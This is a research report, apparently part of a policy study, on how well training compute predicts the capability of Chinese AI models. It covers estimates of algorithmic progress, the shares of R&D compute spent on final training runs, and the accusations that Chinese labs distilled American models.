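Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b represents the quality of a developer's methods and data. Ho and colleagues first estimated k from groups of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, so that only compute varies. They had three such groups, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every other model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the best models. To hold capability fixed while b rises, compute has to fall by a factor of:

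e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6 per year

The result depends heavily on those twelve Llama models. The table shows the rate from each family alone, with capabilities converted to ECI points.

| Family used for the slope | ECI points per tenfold compute | Yearly gain at fixed compute (ECI points) | Yearly fall in compute at fixed capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9.9 | 7.1 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
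| Llama 3.1 | 6.6 | 9.5 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The last column varies fivefold between families, but the yearly gain in points varies only from about six to nine and a half. The last column varies more because it compounds two effects. If compute helps less, methods must have contributed more of the observed improvement, and each point also corresponds to more compute. Predicting a model's score from its compute requires the gain in points, which is much less uncertain than a range from no progress to fiftyfold suggests.

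Ho and colleagues also tried to observe the gain directly by tracking the best scores among models with similar compute. Near 4e24 FLOP, where most of the Chinese flagships are, these scores rose by the equivalent of roughly 10 to 12 ECI points a year, though each figure comes from only nine or ten models. Across all levels of compute, the gains ranged from about two points a year to almost 40.

Fitting one slope to every model with a compute estimate gave 2.7-fold to 3.5-fold progress a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. A regression on both compute and date gave 20-fold progress a year, but it also has difficulty separating the effects of compute from those of better methods.

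Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because some of a distilled model's ability comes from its teacher's compute. Including them barely changes the result, giving fivefold progress instead of sixfold, and the exclusion is hard to apply because developers often don't disclose distillation. It still matters for predictions, because V3 and Qwen3 both learned partly from other models' outputs, and a rate meant for models trained without such help could underestimate their capability.

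### Catch-up progress

A much higher estimate comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that once some model has reached a capability, the compute needed for it falls 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another.

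MIRI calls this catch-up progress and distinguishes it from frontier progress, in which better methods raise the best capability that anyone can reach. A developer that is catching up can train on the outputs of existing models, copy published methods, and aim for a result it knows is possible. Distillation can help it match a stronger model with less compute, but helps the leading developer much less in surpassing its own best model. Most Chinese releases since R1 were catching up with American models.

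The calculation uses Epoch AI's compute figures and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. For each level on the index, in steps of five points, MIRI found the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that level. The median rate is 16-fold per year, and an average that gives more weight to levels with better data is 57-fold.

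The full LessWrong version of the post, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, reports rates for individual levels ranging from twofold to about 30,000-fold. The 30,000-fold rate is for a score of 45, which xAI's Grok 3 reached first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute, but this difference does not reflect a tenfold improvement in training methods during that week. Without this level, the weighted average falls from 57-fold to about 25-fold, while the median hardly changes.

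A commenter objected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B were driving the results. MIRI repeated the analysis without those two and got a weighted average of 44-fold and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The commenter accepted that this answered the main claim but said the median was still more reliable. The median is also better for estimating a new model's capability, because a few extreme slopes strongly affect the weighted average.

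Other biases also affect the median. The method picks the model with the least listed compute at each level, so a mistakenly low figure can set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave about 200-fold, partly because of two such mistakes. Newer models may also have had more training for the tests in the index, though this bias is probably modest. Ho and colleagues checked for it on the ECI's underlying data by comparing benchmarks that leading developers report with ones they don't. Capabilities came out higher on the reported benchmarks by the equivalent of just under three ECI points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

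Reasoning models pose the most serious difficulty because they use more compute for each answer, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to run the model. MIRI replies that running costs are small compared with the budgets of people who might misuse a model, so what matters is whether the model can do a task at all. That is reasonable for judging danger, but it mixes training compute with running compute when the aim is to judge how efficiently a developer trains. MIRI also leaves out post-training because it assumes this takes less than 10% of pre-training compute for most models, a share DeepSeek had already exceeded with V3.2.

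MIRI's overall estimate, which takes earlier studies into account, is 20-fold progress a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8e24 FLOP, and MIRI used its estimate to predict that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9e23 FLOP. The commenter predicted 3e23 FLOP, which implies 13-fold progress, so MIRI and the commenter disagreed less than their exchange suggested.

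Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index before the forecast's deadline, so a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. The ECI allows a partial check of the forecast. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash scored within half a point of V3.2-Exp on the ECI five months later, and its pre-training took about 6.5e23 FLOP if Alibaba used as many tokens as for Qwen3. That amount of compute would fall within both of the forecasters' 80% intervals, seven months before the deadline.

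### Gains that grow with scale

These rates all assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small transformers and small LSTMs, the design that transformers began to replace in 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

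Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the typical training compute for a notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving in compute from the switch to early transformers. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text saves another 3.7-fold, if developers had been following an influential 2020 formula that recommended too little text. All the other changes the team counted save only 2.6-fold. Together, these savings multiply to about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold.

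The experiments also show that multiplying separate savings together can overstate the combined saving. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold combined saving over the LSTM, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. The same may be true of Moonshot's separately measured savings.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from algorithmic progress. If that still holds, a developer limited to 4e24 FLOP gains less from the same new method than one with 4e26, and an estimate that applies one yearly rate of algorithmic progress to both would tend to overestimate the smaller developer's model. A shortage of chips would also make methods that work better at larger scale harder to discover, since they look unimpressive in small trials. Barnett's earlier catalogue of innovations suggested instead that export controls would do little to slow algorithmic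 progress.

It is unclear whether this still holds. DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and Meta all use transformers, so the largest gain in the study cannot explain differences between them. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017, the remaining advantage barely depended on scale. The compute saving from Moonshot's attention residuals also seems to grow only slowly with scale, if at all. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same effect and found that the benefit of compute appeared to rise over time, but the increase was well within the margin of error. Reinforcement learning could be different, but none of these experiments tested it.

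The extrapolation also spans several orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the measured slope would change the 352-fold figure considerably. The largest network had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of V3's active parameter count. The study ran no experiments of its own on training data, and Epoch AI argues that better data probably accounts for much of the progress that people attribute to algorithms.

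### Why the yearly rates disagree

The table compares the main estimates, including the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and others published in 2024 from 231 models. Many later authors quote this rate as threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it more exactly as 2.7-fold a year, which means the compute required halves every 8.4 months.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly factor | Range |
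|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, from extrapolated experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | — |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.5–64, as later recalculated |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress among non-reasoning models, 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.5 | — |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 best guess | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 |
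| MIRI | Catch-up with existing capabilities, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2–200 |

The differences matter for policy. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. To keep a compute threshold at the same capability level after two years, a regulator would have to lower it ninefold at the bottom of that range and 3,600-fold at the top.

Reasoning accounts for part of the gap. According to Epoch AI's article, early reasoning models bring a gain equivalent to about ten times as much pre-training compute on some science and mathematics tests. If developers made that gain once within two years, on top of threefold yearly progress in pre-training, the total would be 3² × 10, or 90-fold. This averages about 9.5-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The average is a poor guide to the following two years unless there is another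 equally important advance.

The choice of reference model can make even more difference. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Their efficiency doesn't grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because the advantage stays at twofold. The capability level also affects the estimate. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an earlier article on image recognition, explains that algorithmic progress looks small when the target is easy, since old methods could reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, old methods might need almost unlimited compute, so nearly all the improvement seems to come from algorithms.

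Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three sources that all imply a halving time of six to eight months. One concerns pre-training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third is based on the falling price of using models. Epoch AI's article adds that the 2024 estimate assumed every laboratory's methods were equally good. Parker Whitfill, who criticizes that assumption, has argued that progress could be up to nine times slower than the estimate.

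The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, which gives a rough test of which rates of algorithmic progress are plausible. Gundlach and colleagues cite 4.1-fold annual growth in compute for notable models. If the compute of leading models grew at that rate and each tenfold increase added nine points, more compute would account for 5.5 of the 14 points. The other 8.5 would correspond to about ninefold algorithmic progress a year. The result would be 24-fold if a tenfold increase in compute added seven points, and about fivefold if it added eleven.

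At sixtyfold annual progress and nine points per tenfold, a developer that never increased its compute would gain 16 points a year, two more than the frontier. Chinese developers did increase their compute, and they have not been closing the gap nearly that fast. A sixtyfold rate may describe the drop in compute needed for some model to match an old result, but it is too high to predict what a given developer will achieve. Rates between threefold and sixteenfold fit the scores better.

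Epoch AI suggests that such fast software progress makes it less surprising that DeepSeek came so close to o1, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. At tenfold progress a year, the required compute would fall by a factor of just over two in four months, but the speculative figure for o1 implies that R1 used a tenth as much compute as o1. Distillation, ordinary variation between models or a wrong guess about o1's compute would have to explain the remaining factor of almost five.

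### Predicting the score of a 4e24 FLOP model

The table shows how someone in January 2025 could have predicted the ECI score of a reasoning model trained with 4e24 FLOP and released a year after R1. The predictions start from R1 and use the usual slope, one with threefold yearly progress and the other with sixteenfold.

| Step | Threefold progress | Sixteenfold progress |
|---|---|---|
| R1's score | 139.9 | 139.9 |
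| Slightly more compute: 9 × log10(4.0 / 3.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| One year of progress: 9 × log10(rate) | +4.3 | +10.8 |
| Predicted score | 144.7 | 151.2 |
| 80% band, from the scatter of Chinese flagships | 142–148 | 148–154 |
| 80% band, from the 41-fold spread | 137–152 | 144–158 |
| The same, if R1 was itself an ordinary draw from that spread | 134–155 | 141–162 |

The 41-fold spread gives a band of 9 × log10(6.4), or 7.3 points on either side. The band in the last row is wider because the prediction starts from R1 alone, and R1 may also have been unusually efficient or inefficient. If R1's deviation is independent of the predicted model's, the band grows by a factor of √2, to 10.3 points. Starting from the average of several models could reduce this part of the error.

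Even at the lower rate, the widest band runs from about the level of V3 to five points above GPT-5. At 14 points a year, its 21 points equal a year and a half of frontier progress. The narrowest band covers less than five months of progress, but an estimator could justify it only for a flagship from a developer with a known record.

DeepSeek-V3.2 came close to this hypothetical model. It used 4.2e24 FLOP, came out seven weeks before the date of the prediction and scored 146.5. This score falls within all three bands for threefold progress and within the two wider bands for sixteenfold progress.

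The error from uncertainty about the yearly rate grows with the time an estimate covers, unlike the variation between individual models. After one year, the predictions from the two rates differ by 6.5 points. An estimate that started from GPT-4 instead would cover almost three years, and the two predictions for the same model would be about 132 and 150. Starting from a recent model with well-documented compute therefore improves accuracy more than choosing the right rate.

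## Compute that the declared training run leaves out

A declared compute figure leaves out the compute used for experiments, data generation and unreleased models. If the developer trained on the outputs of another company's stronger model, the figure also leaves out the compute used to train that model. If Chinese developers relied on this uncounted compute more than others do, their models would look more efficient than they are. The few company accounts available suggest they don't spend an unusually large share on experiments. Training on American models' outputs is a better explanation for the apparent efficiency, and it might reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold.

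### Experiments in the company accounts

When MiniMax and Zhipu listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed their spending on R&D compute, which covers final training runs and all other compute used to build models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these totals with the cost of the final runs. They matched each total to the models released in a twelve-month period that began one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's R&D some months before releasing it.

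Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting their training compute into GPU-hours and multiplying by a price. They used the H800's peak of 9.89e14 operations per second in a 16-bit format, and assumed 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, less for reinforcement learning, and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of these inputs to see how much the result varied. For GLM-4.5, values near the middle of the ranges give:

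4.4e24 / (9.89e14 × 0.23 × 3,600) × $2.12 ≈ $11 million

That is about 5% of what Zhipu spent on R&D compute in the matching year. The table gives the shares for all of each company's released models and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the previous two.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
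|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The declared runs therefore leave out most of the compute at all three companies. MiniMax advertised a cost of $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning, which is 0.4% of its R&D compute spending for the year.

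The omitted compute doesn't explain why Chinese models look efficient. Compute-based estimates use every developer's final runs, so the omission cancels out if everyone omits about the same share. Counting all R&D compute would make MiniMax and Zhipu look more economical compared with OpenAI. OpenAI's final runs cost about 15 times as much as MiniMax's, but its total R&D compute cost 35 times as much. For Zhipu, the ratios are 18 and 23.

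Omitted experiments would also have to be enormous to explain V3's result against Llama 3.1-405B, whose final training run used 11.5 times as much compute. If that run was 10% of the total compute behind Llama, V3's final run would have to be under 1% of the total behind V3 for the two totals to match. The shares for the three companies in the table are all far higher than that. But Denain and Wu had no accounts for DeepSeek or Moonshot, the developers whose models have done best for their compute.

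If most R&D money goes on finding out what works, a company that learns this from the leaders can skip much of that cost and spend a larger share on its final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% share fits this idea, but Zhipu's 12.3% hardly does. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding that training cost lowers the share to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the R&D total still includes the other work on Hailuo. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

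All these shares are rough. V3's computation per GPU-hour corresponds to about 34% utilisation on the scale used in the estimates. If MiniMax and Zhipu trained that efficiently, their final runs cost about a third less than estimated, and the shares fall accordingly. Zhipu's total covers only fees paid to outside computing providers, not hardware it owns. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

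### The distillation accusations

Distillation, as the press loosely uses the term, means training a model on text generated by a stronger model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this with its Claude models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mainly targeted coding and tool use, while DeepSeek targeted reasoning and had Claude grade answers.

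Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) extended the accusation to seven Chinese laboratories and gave much larger numbers. The table combines both sets of claims and adds the releases that the exchanges could plausibly have influenced.

| Developer | Exchanges claimed | Period | Releases possibly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Before late February 2026 | V4 |
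| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Before late February 2026 | Kimi K2.5 or K2.6 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 | Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Before late February 2026 | — |
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 | Qwen 3.7 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | GLM-5.3 |

The dates limit what these claims can explain. Nearly all the Chinese models with both a compute figure and an ECI score came out in 2025, before most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's outputs to improve models including Qwen 3.5 and 3.6. But Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash in February 2026, so exchanges from May to July can't account for its surprisingly high score, though earlier exchanges might.

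OpenAI's accusations go back further, to concerns it began raising privately soon after R1's release, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a House committee, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. Ruberry's (2026) *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* reports that OpenAI accused Moonshot as well on 30 September. The Moonshot case looks small. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* puts it at 16,000 requests during spikes on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot had launched K3, and OpenAI conceded that the attempts were "not necessarily successful".

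A more serious claim is that two newer models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and an updated V4.1-Flash, relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays this claim from a report based on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical records to support it.

Moonshot denied in July that it had created K3 through distillation. In September it declined to comment on Anthropic's report, and DeepSeek did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) covered the accusation against it in June. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published by the state-run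 Global Times, reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique. The ministry's second argument may be a fair reply to a charge of theft, but if distillation is common, it affects the models, and therefore compute-based estimates of them, whether or not anyone has broken a rule.

Outsiders can't check the numbers, since they come from the American companies' own records. Those companies also have a stake in the claims. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it accuses and supports export controls, and it argues that because of distillation, rapid Chinese progress shouldn't count as evidence against the controls. When American officials made similar claims about K3 in July, researchers objected that evidence was lacking (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi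 K3*).

A model's outputs are only weak evidence of distillation. Zhipu's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because it could result from training on AI-generated text from the web. Epoch AI mentions an analysis of characteristic words and phrases which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. It also mentions suspicions that Anthropic's models were trained on outputs from DeepSeek's. Two companies separately report distillation of American models, so some seems likely, but the amounts are uncertain.

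### How much the data helps

The number of exchanges is not very informative until it is converted into tokens. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, converts the February figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax and Moonshot together would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data totaled 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks using ten times as much would be reasonable. He concludes that the two companies had enough data to improve their post-training meaningfully, though he wouldn't call it a crucial factor. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on V4.

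At the same rate, those 150,000 exchanges contain between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens. That isn't obviously too few to matter, since Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to teach R1's reasoning to much smaller models. But those models were learning to reason at length for the first time, whereas V4's developers already had strong reasoning models, so Lambert is probably right about V4. His conclusion may not hold for the campaigns that Anthropic reported later. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, up to a tenth of Qwen3's training text, although Alibaba reportedly used some of them for research and engineering instead of training.

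The clearest evidence of the effect comes from DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The table gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science test GPQA.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
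| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

By the 6 × N × D rule, one pass over 4 billion tokens with the 32-billion-parameter model takes 7.7e20 FLOP, or about 0.02% of V3's pre-training compute. Judging by Epoch AI's comparison, a developer would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the distilled models' GPQA scores by pre-training alone, and hundreds of times as much or more to match their MATH scores. The table also shows the limits of distillation, since the smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on AIME and GPQA.

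For general capability, Epoch AI relies on two rougher cases. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of their training tokens and therefore, by the rule, a sixth of their pre-training compute. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most that sixfold reduction. OpenAI's mini models run fast enough that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially tests of factual recall.

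From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds nine ECI points, a threefold saving is equivalent to 4.3 points and a sixfold saving to 7.0.

The best Chinese reasoning models since R1 beat the prediction from GPT-4 by seven to eight points, while gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 beat it by three to four. The difference of about four points corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in compute, so a threefold saving from distillation would be enough to explain it. This is only a possibility, because nobody has measured how much the 2025 Chinese models learned from American ones. OpenAI may also have trained gpt-oss-120b on the outputs of its own larger models, in which case both sides benefited from distillation.

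Some researchers think distillation has a smaller effect. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that a frontier model's outputs are an efficient way to start a model off on reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them wouldn't hamper the laboratories much. Lambert gives a reason in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Another model's outputs are most useful during fine-tuning, when a developer moves into a new field. The model then has to improve through reinforcement learning on its own attempts, which those outputs can't replace. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, distillation should contribute less to the final result. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came too late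 to help with K3 or GLM-5.2.

Anthropic estimates that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers obtain from Claude by 90–99%, according to IBTimes UK. This natural experiment might help to show whether distillation is essential to the Chinese models' performance. If it is, the Chinese models that follow should be less capable than their compute would otherwise predict. The results will be hard to interpret if developers have switched to OpenAI's models, as the same article reports.

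Distillation may also raise benchmark scores more than general ability. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, warned that distilled products could appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. CAISI's held-out software test only weakly supports this. V4-Pro scored much lower on that test than on the public one, as did GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI presumably distilled from a larger model, but Claude Opus 4.8's score dropped almost as much.

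Anthropic disagrees that the gains stay narrow. In its experiments, distilling general reasoning also improved a model's abilities in biology and hacking, even when the text used for distillation contained little about either. A developer can also use distillation to target one field directly. Anthropic claims that Zhipu did this before releasing GLM-5.3, by collecting solutions to hacking challenges from another American laboratory's top model. Ruberry reports that Anthropic later warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking. If both claims are right, a government could estimate a model's general capability accurately and still badly underestimate its ability in the field that worries the government most.

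### Undeclared chips

Some also suspect that DeepSeek had better hardware than it admitted. According to a headline in Deccan Herald, an official said that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's best chip despite the American ban. There seems to be no public record of how many of these chips the company has or how long it used them. DeepSeek itself has named two Nvidia chips, the H800 and the older A100, but hasn't said which chip it used to train V4.

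If the official is right, the compute figures for DeepSeek's models could still be correct, because the 6 × N × D rule doesn't depend on the chip. Secret chips would make a model look too efficient only if DeepSeek also used them for training it didn't report, such as long reinforcement learning. Even hiding half of V4-Pro's training tokens would lower its predicted score by only 2.7 points, less than a threefold compute saving from distillation would add.

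Undeclared chips would be a bigger problem for a government that infers a developer's capacity from the chips the developer can legally buy. The government would underestimate how many experiments the developer can run and how large its next model could be, though the government's compute estimate for the last released model might still be correct.

### The teacher's compute

A developer that trains its model on the outputs of another company's model, a practice called distillation, can declare its training compute truthfully and still mislead anyone who infers capability from it. The compute used to train the original model belongs in the other company's declaration, perhaps in another country. Inspectors would not find that compute even if they visited all of the developer's data centres.

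Adding the compute used to generate the borrowed text hardly changes the estimate. Suppose the teacher has 100 billion active parameters, a figure chosen for illustration because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's. At two operations per parameter per token, 400 billion tokens take:

2 × (100 × 10^9) × (400 × 10^9) = 8 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 2% of a 4e24 FLOP training run and adds less than a tenth of an ECI point to the predicted score. Adding the teacher's entire training compute would overcorrect, because the adjustment would be the same whether the developer had used a thousand answers or a hundred million. If the teacher were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.3e25 FLOP to train, the same student's total would rise ninefold and its predicted score by 8.7 points.

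A multiplier on the student's own compute seems more sensible. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of three to six, a 4e24 FLOP run with access to a much stronger teacher is equivalent to about 1.2e25 to 2.4e25 FLOP without one. An estimator should apply the multiplier only when starting from a model trained without such a teacher. If OpenAI is right about how DeepSeek trained R1, a prediction that starts from R1 may already include the benefit of distillation, and applying the multiplier would count it twice.

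The multiplier also depends on what the leading companies sell. According to Interconnects, a developer that can't obtain enough chips can get more compute by buying a model's outputs. If American companies stopped selling access to their best models, this saving would shrink, and estimates that had worked for years would suddenly become too high. The leading developer also has no stronger model to learn from except its own unreleased ones. A multiplier that works for Chinese models today would therefore overestimate a Chinese model that had taken the lead, unless its developer had found another source of efficiency.

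### Dependence between the releases

The efficient Chinese models released since R1 are not independent enough for lucky choices to average out across them. The eleven with scores and results on the dated test come from only about five pre-training runs. R1's May version, V3.1 and V3.2 are built on V3, while K2 Thinking and K2.5 are built on K2. The four models that kept pace most closely with the prediction from R1 come from those two bases. If V3's pre-training went unusually well, every later model built on it benefited.

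A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this could matter:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If n releases deviate from their predicted scores with an average correlation of r between their deviations, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent tests. Eleven releases are therefore equivalent to about 3.7 independent tests if r is 0.2, and to fewer than two if r is 0.5. Nobody has measured r for these models.

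Models from different developers are also connected. V3 and K2, for example, have similar architectures, and if Anthropic is right, seven Chinese laboratories have trained models on Claude's outputs. A better version of Claude could then raise all seven laboratories' scores within a few months, which would look like separate efficiency breakthroughs.

Comparisons with American models can have the same problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American company Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began fine-tuning it with text generated by Kimi K2.5. A same-compute comparison of those two models would partly compare a model with one it learned from. New pre-training runs such as V4-Pro and K3 are more informative than further versions of V3 and K2, but they come from the same two developers, and Anthropic accuses both of learning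 from Claude.

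## Whether analysts changed their efficiency assumptions

In January 2025, most analysts who published a figure put algorithmic progress at three- or fourfold a year and argued that DeepSeek's models were consistent with that rate. Some later estimates are much higher, mainly because they count kinds of progress that the older ones left out. The clearer change, prompted by Chinese developers, is that analysts now often cite distillation to explain how those developers keep up with so little compute. Regulators don't seem to have changed any compute threshold because of these models.

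### DeepSeek as an expected result

Epoch AI published two newsletter articles on DeepSeek soon after R1 came out. One of them, *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, uses Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance falls about threefold a year, and adds that counting post-training would make the rate faster. The article acknowledges that V3 matched Llama 3.1-405B with about a tenth of the compute, but argues that this isn't "highly unusual". Threefold yearly progress can't support that judgement by itself, because it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.6 over the five months between the two models' releases.

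Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* compares DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute and did much worse on benchmarks. It attributes the difference to V3's newer architecture and possibly to better data. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was still about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic in software efficiency. If so, V3 looked exceptional partly because outsiders could compare its compute only with that of open-weight models such as Meta's.

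Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion from costs in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He wrote that his team had estimated in 2020 that algorithmic progress was 1.68-fold a year, and that he would now guess about fourfold. He did not give DeepSeek as a reason for the higher number. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. At fourfold yearly progress, an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, so even a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best".

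That conclusion depends on how good V3 was. Suppose Sonnet cost $30 million, making V3 a little over five times cheaper. If V3 was also worse by a factor of two, DeepSeek's efficiency gain was only about 2.7-fold, slightly below Amodei's trend. On the ECI, however, V3 scored 3.1 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equivalent to about 2.2 times as much compute. The gain would then be almost twelvefold, at least three times what he expected. The index may overrate open-weight models, and Amodei relied partly on Anthropic's internal tests and on real-world coding, where he found Sonnet much better. But Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and outsiders can't check its internal tests.

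SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also considered fourfold efficiency gains a year normal. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) pointed out that GPT-4o, which V3 had beaten, was from May 2024. Their rate implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4o would have fallen 2.2-fold by December. They did not calculate whether V3 achieved a larger reduction, because GPT-4o's compute is unpublished.

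Most of their article concerns what DeepSeek had spent. They called the $6 million figure wrong as a total and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20), which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. These estimates make DeepSeek look much less like a small company with few resources, but they don't change the figure of 3.3e24 FLOP for V3's final run.

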